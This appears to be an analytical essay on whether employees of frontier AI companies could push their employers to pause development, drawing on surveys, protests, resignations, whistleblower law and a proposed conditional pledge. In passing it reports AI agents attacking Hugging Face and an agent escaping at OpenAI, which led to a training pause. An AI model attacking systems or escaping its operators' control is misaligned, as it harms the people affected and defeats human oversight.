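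Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also mentioned a delay to pretraining, presumably the one Amodei announced six days later. If so, the article did not cause the delay. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", but it had withdrawn a more specific promise in February.

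Anonymity lets people describe confidential work without losing their jobs. With this many sources, it is very unlikely that the debate is imaginary, but we can't tell from the article how common each opinion is. By the LinkedIn figures that thezvi reproduced in July, the two companies had about 16,000 employees. Two dozen people would be 0.15 percent of them, even if every source worked there. Unhappy employees are probably also more willing to talk to a reporter. Some sources may have had other motives, since Anthropic had listed on the stock market five days earlier and investors may like to hear that a company's secret models are extraordinarily powerful.

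### What surveys add

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that the concern extends well beyond safety campaigners. However, the figure combines people who want to slow development somewhat with people who want to stop it, and it covers AI researchers in general rather than the staff of frontier companies specifically.

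For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about when this would happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. Interviews with 25 selected experts cannot show what share of a company's staff wants a pause.

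The largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found much less concern. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9 percent thought the risks were greater. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent gave an answer about existential risk. Another 4 percent mentioned alignment and control, and nearly 11 percent mentioned malicious use.

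These results are weak evidence about a pause at a frontier company. The question about worries allowed only one answer, so someone who chose disinformation might also fear extinction. About 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Only 5.3 percent of those invited finished the survey, since the reported response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started it. Most importantly, the researchers answered two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

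Beliefs about whether AI can be stopped may also affect whether people want to stop it. Tech Brew (2025), describing what appears to be the same survey, reported that researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. If this belief leads them to favour speed, evidence that a pause is feasible could increase support for one.

The surveys differed in their respondents and questions, so sampling and wording may partly explain the apparent shift from calm in 2024 to alarm in 2026. No one seems to have asked frontier company employees, in a published survey, which work they would stop, for how long, and what they would give up to do so.

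### What employees can do

| Action | Cost to the employee | What it can stop directly |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting internally | Perhaps some standing with managers | Nothing, unless managers agree |
| Signing a public letter | Usually small, and smaller if anonymous | Nothing |
| Whistleblowing | Possible retaliation, which the law partly restricts | Nothing, though a regulator may act |
| Refusing particular work | Perhaps the job | One project, if replacements are scarce |
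| Resigning | Salary and shares not yet earned | That person's own work |
| Signing a conditional pledge | Little until enough others sign, then months of work and perhaps the job | The work of everyone who signed and complies |

Objections have the most influence when they come from senior staff. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported this on 9 September. OpenAI paused training less than two weeks later, but it did so because an agent had escaped.

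Ordinary researchers were also worried by then. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the company Every, described "a lot of real concern internally" in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). He said researchers had learned that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack was older and more widespread than they had thought. Shipper does not work at OpenAI, so his account is second-hand. The concern may have made it easier for executives to justify the summer pause, but the attack alone gave them a strong reason to stop.

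### Protests over military work

The clearest success for a staff protest at a large AI developer came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles limiting its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

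This was easier than stopping frontier training would be. The employees objected to one contract, which Google could drop without anyone else's permission and which was a tiny part of its business, whereas training better models is the core business of OpenAI and Anthropic. The victory also had limits that matter for a pause. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2025 Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

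Bloomberg reported in 2018 that a small group of Google engineers had gone further than signing and refused to build a security feature the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and that managers postponed it. A few people can delay a project if it depends on their skills. Specialists in pretraining might be able to delay a training run in the same way, but no such refusal is publicly known.

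In 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI asked their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. In their letter, quoted by TechRadar, the employees accused officials of trying to divide the companies: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

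Companies face this assurance problem over a pause, and employees are well placed to help because they can tell one another what their employers are considering. The letter is not known to have changed either company's decisions, and both had been retreating from their bans on military use since 2024.

The signers of the military letter demanded something of their own employers. The larger group that signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July addressed the US government instead, so a company could endorse their statement without changing its own practices.

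### The threat to leave OpenAI in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed how much power staff could have. The board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Within five days, Altman was chief executive again and most of the board had left.

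The threat to leave was credible because nearly all the staff joined it and could work elsewhere. OpenAI would have kept its computers and models but lost the people who knew how to improve them. Staff also had a specific demand that the board could meet immediately.

The employees were not asking for a pause, however. The board had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and staff helped remove most of the directors who had tried to use its independence. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A demand to stop training would put similar wealth at risk, and in July 2026 only about 3 percent of OpenAI's staff had signed even the request to prepare for a slowdown. The 2023 revolt shows that the company can't ignore its employees when they are united, but also that they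 may unite in support of growth.

### Resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote posts accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

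Coxon criticized the companies' safety work as inadequate under competitive pressure, but did not dismiss it as fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon said researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such capabilities.

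Two current Anthropic employees agreed in public, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, and stayed at the company.

Their different choices make it hard to infer someone's opinion of the danger from whether they leave. Hubinger can still influence research and tell colleagues when something looks wrong. Coxon gave up that influence but reached a large audience. Fortune reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after the resignation, though he had already signed the July statement and cited other reasons.

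Earlier departures had no visible effect on the pace of development. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that people at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies quit or publicly warned about AI in February 2026. That month, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Resignation can even speed up the race if the people who leave start a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up their company in 2021, which many OpenAI employees saw as a rebuke of Altman's approach. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023. Anthropic had been holding Claude back for safety research, but rumours in mid-November 2022 about its project spurred Altman to order a chatbot as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of that month.

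### Whistleblowing and the law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI. Only seven gave their names, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies accountable, but that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking.

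In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign despite expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

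The letter asked for anonymous channels to company boards, regulators and independent experts. California adopted part of this request in SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally and update them on the response. The law also forbids retaliation against certain employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company.

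These protections are narrower than they may sound:

- They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify.
- The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
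- They protect reports to particular recipients, so they do not clearly cover a post on social media.

SB 53 also does not give anyone the right to refuse work or stop a training run. It does little for an employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast but has no specific danger or violation to report. The law is more useful once a pause has begun, because an employee who saw the company secretly training a model could report the training if the company's public statements about its safety practices were false.

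### A pledge that binds only if others sign

An employee who stops work alone makes the full sacrifice but slows the company very little. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a conditional pledge to address this problem. Each signer would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company signed too. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

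The proposal would start with a survey asking employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and what prevents them. If enough were interested, a website would then verify each signer's employer, keep names secret until the condition was met, and publish running totals without naming the companies. Signers could withdraw if their circumstances changed. The proposal was inspired by biologists who agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

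Fifty might be a realistic value for N, the number of employees required from each company. But fifty people would be only about 0.5 percent of OpenAI's employees, and their absence might barely slow the company unless they held crucial jobs. Requiring several hundred would make the stoppage more effective but much less likely to start.

The requirement that every company take part is also a problem, because it lets the least willing workforce decide the result. The proposal counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as frontier companies. If everyone who signed the July statement on its first day had also taken the pledge, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would each have passed 50 signatures. But thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing from the statement, so the pledge would not have taken effect. Leaving out the reluctant companies would fix that,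 but would let them catch up.

Employees would also need to trust the website. According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address, and a leak could expose people before enough others had joined to protect them. Some employees could not afford months without pay. Those on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might face consequences beyond dismissal.

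No such pledge appears to have been launched. Even an unsuccessful one could be informative, since its totals would show how many people were willing to make a sacrifice. The proposal suggests that if few signed, governments would have more reason to doubt that the industry can regulate itself.

### What weakens support

Shares give employees a personal stake in rapid growth. A hypothetical employee with $3 million in shares and a $500,000 salary would lose about $58,000 by taking six weeks of unpaid leave, but $300,000 if the share price fell 10 percent. That employee might accept the leave and still oppose a pause at the company.

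A pause would not necessarily lower the share price. Heath (2026) wrote in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that it was "hard not to imagine a strong market reaction" if a listed company paused as OpenAI did in the summer. Anthropic was listed by the time it announced its delay, and its shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, though other news probably contributed. The employee in the example would have gained $477,000. A longer pause could lower the price if it let rivals take customers, and staff may fear that loss even if it never happens.

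A stock market listing also lets employees see the value of their shares every day and eventually sell them. Newly listed companies commonly forbid staff to sell for several months, which keeps their wealth tied to the share price. After that, the listing could strengthen or weaken support for a pause. People who have sold enough can afford to object or resign, while those still waiting to earn their shares have more to lose by leaving.

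Employees are becoming easier to replace, which threatens their bargaining power. Companies can hire from a rival or reassign staff, and AI agents now do part of the research. A commenter on the pledge proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that there may not be long left in which a walkout could have a major effect. Staff therefore have the most power before AI research is largely automated, when the evidence of danger is also weaker.

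Support for a pause within a company weakens when worried employees leave. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees favour a pause and 40 of them resign, the share falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent. If the company replaces those 40 with people who are comfortable with the pace, the share stays at about 6 percent. The company might then seem more united even though nobody has changed their mind.

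### What strengthens it

Losing a few leading researchers could delay a project more than losing a hundred newer employees. The July statement won far more support among the best-known staff than among staff in general. But the best-known staff also tend to own the most shares and have the most influence inside the company, so they may see less reason to leave.

Employees can also use their power when choosing a job. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies partly on this. He says rivals become much more interested in a practice once recruits cite it as their reason for joining Anthropic.

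This is plausible, since companies compete hard for researchers and would want to know why they lost one. But Amodei is describing his own company's appeal, and a rival may take an interest without changing its conduct. He also names no case in which a candidate's reasons led another company to pause. A company can copy a practice that helps with hiring much more easily when it doesn't have to give up much. Anthropic could also lose candidates to its rivals if candidates came to see those rivals as more careful.

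### What staff consent would mean

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said it asked its staff to approve any of the 2026 pauses, and there is no public record of a vote. Both companies linked their summer pauses to incidents involving their models, though executives may well have consulted senior researchers informally. It is also unclear whether the more than 100 people Anthropic moved to safety and security in November volunteered.

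OpenAI's August procedure for alerts comes closest to giving staff control. It lets the employees on duty stop a single run in an emergency, but they cannot decide whether the company should train its next model.

Staying in a job is also poor evidence of consent. One concern in the pledge proposal is that the public may conclude the risks are small because the people who understand the technology best keep working on it. Hubinger's case shows why this would be a mistake. Someone may stay because they hope to make the work safer, because they think a rival would be worse, or because they need the income or a visa.

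A company that wanted real consent would have to decide whose consent counted. If all employees voted, salespeople could outvote the safety team. If only the safety team voted, a small group that managers had chosen would decide for everyone. Employees who owned shares would have a conflict of interest either way. What employees were voting on would matter as much as who voted, since they might support delaying a release but oppose a limit on research.

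An outside organisation could instead run an anonymous poll before each large training run and publish the results, broken down by employees' type of work. It could ask whether employees think the run should start, what would change their minds, and whether they feel free to object. Management could still ignore the results, but would have to do so publicly. The poll would not settle Coxon's objection that companies should not make these decisions alone, because employees are no more representative of the public than executives are.

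### Whether signing predicts sacrifice

No published study has tracked what people did after signing a letter on AI. In the Google protest, about 4,000 employees signed the petition against Maven and about a dozen reportedly resigned over it, roughly one for every 330 signatures. This is a rough guide to how many signers will leave, because Google gave in and most of them had no need to resign.

OpenAI's employees also never had to carry out their threat in 2023. Some signers of the 2024 letter, including Kokotajlo, had made their sacrifice before they signed. Their signatures are good evidence of commitment, but they do not show that signing leads people to make sacrifices later.

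Some executives who signed the July statement later accepted delays in their companies' work. Amodei postponed a training run, and Pachocki's company paused training in September. But they had the authority to make or influence those decisions, and incidents had given both companies other reasons to be careful. Ordinary signers are not known to have walked out since July, even though Altman, Amodei and several of their colleagues say publicly that the current pace is dangerous.

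Researchers could use the July list to run a better test. They could compare the named signers with colleagues of similar age, seniority and job who did not sign, and track who resigns, moves to safety work or refuses a project over the next few years. They would also need to ask the same people the same questions each year, since someone who signed in July 2026 may no longer want a slowdown after the shares have doubled or a rival has taken the lead.
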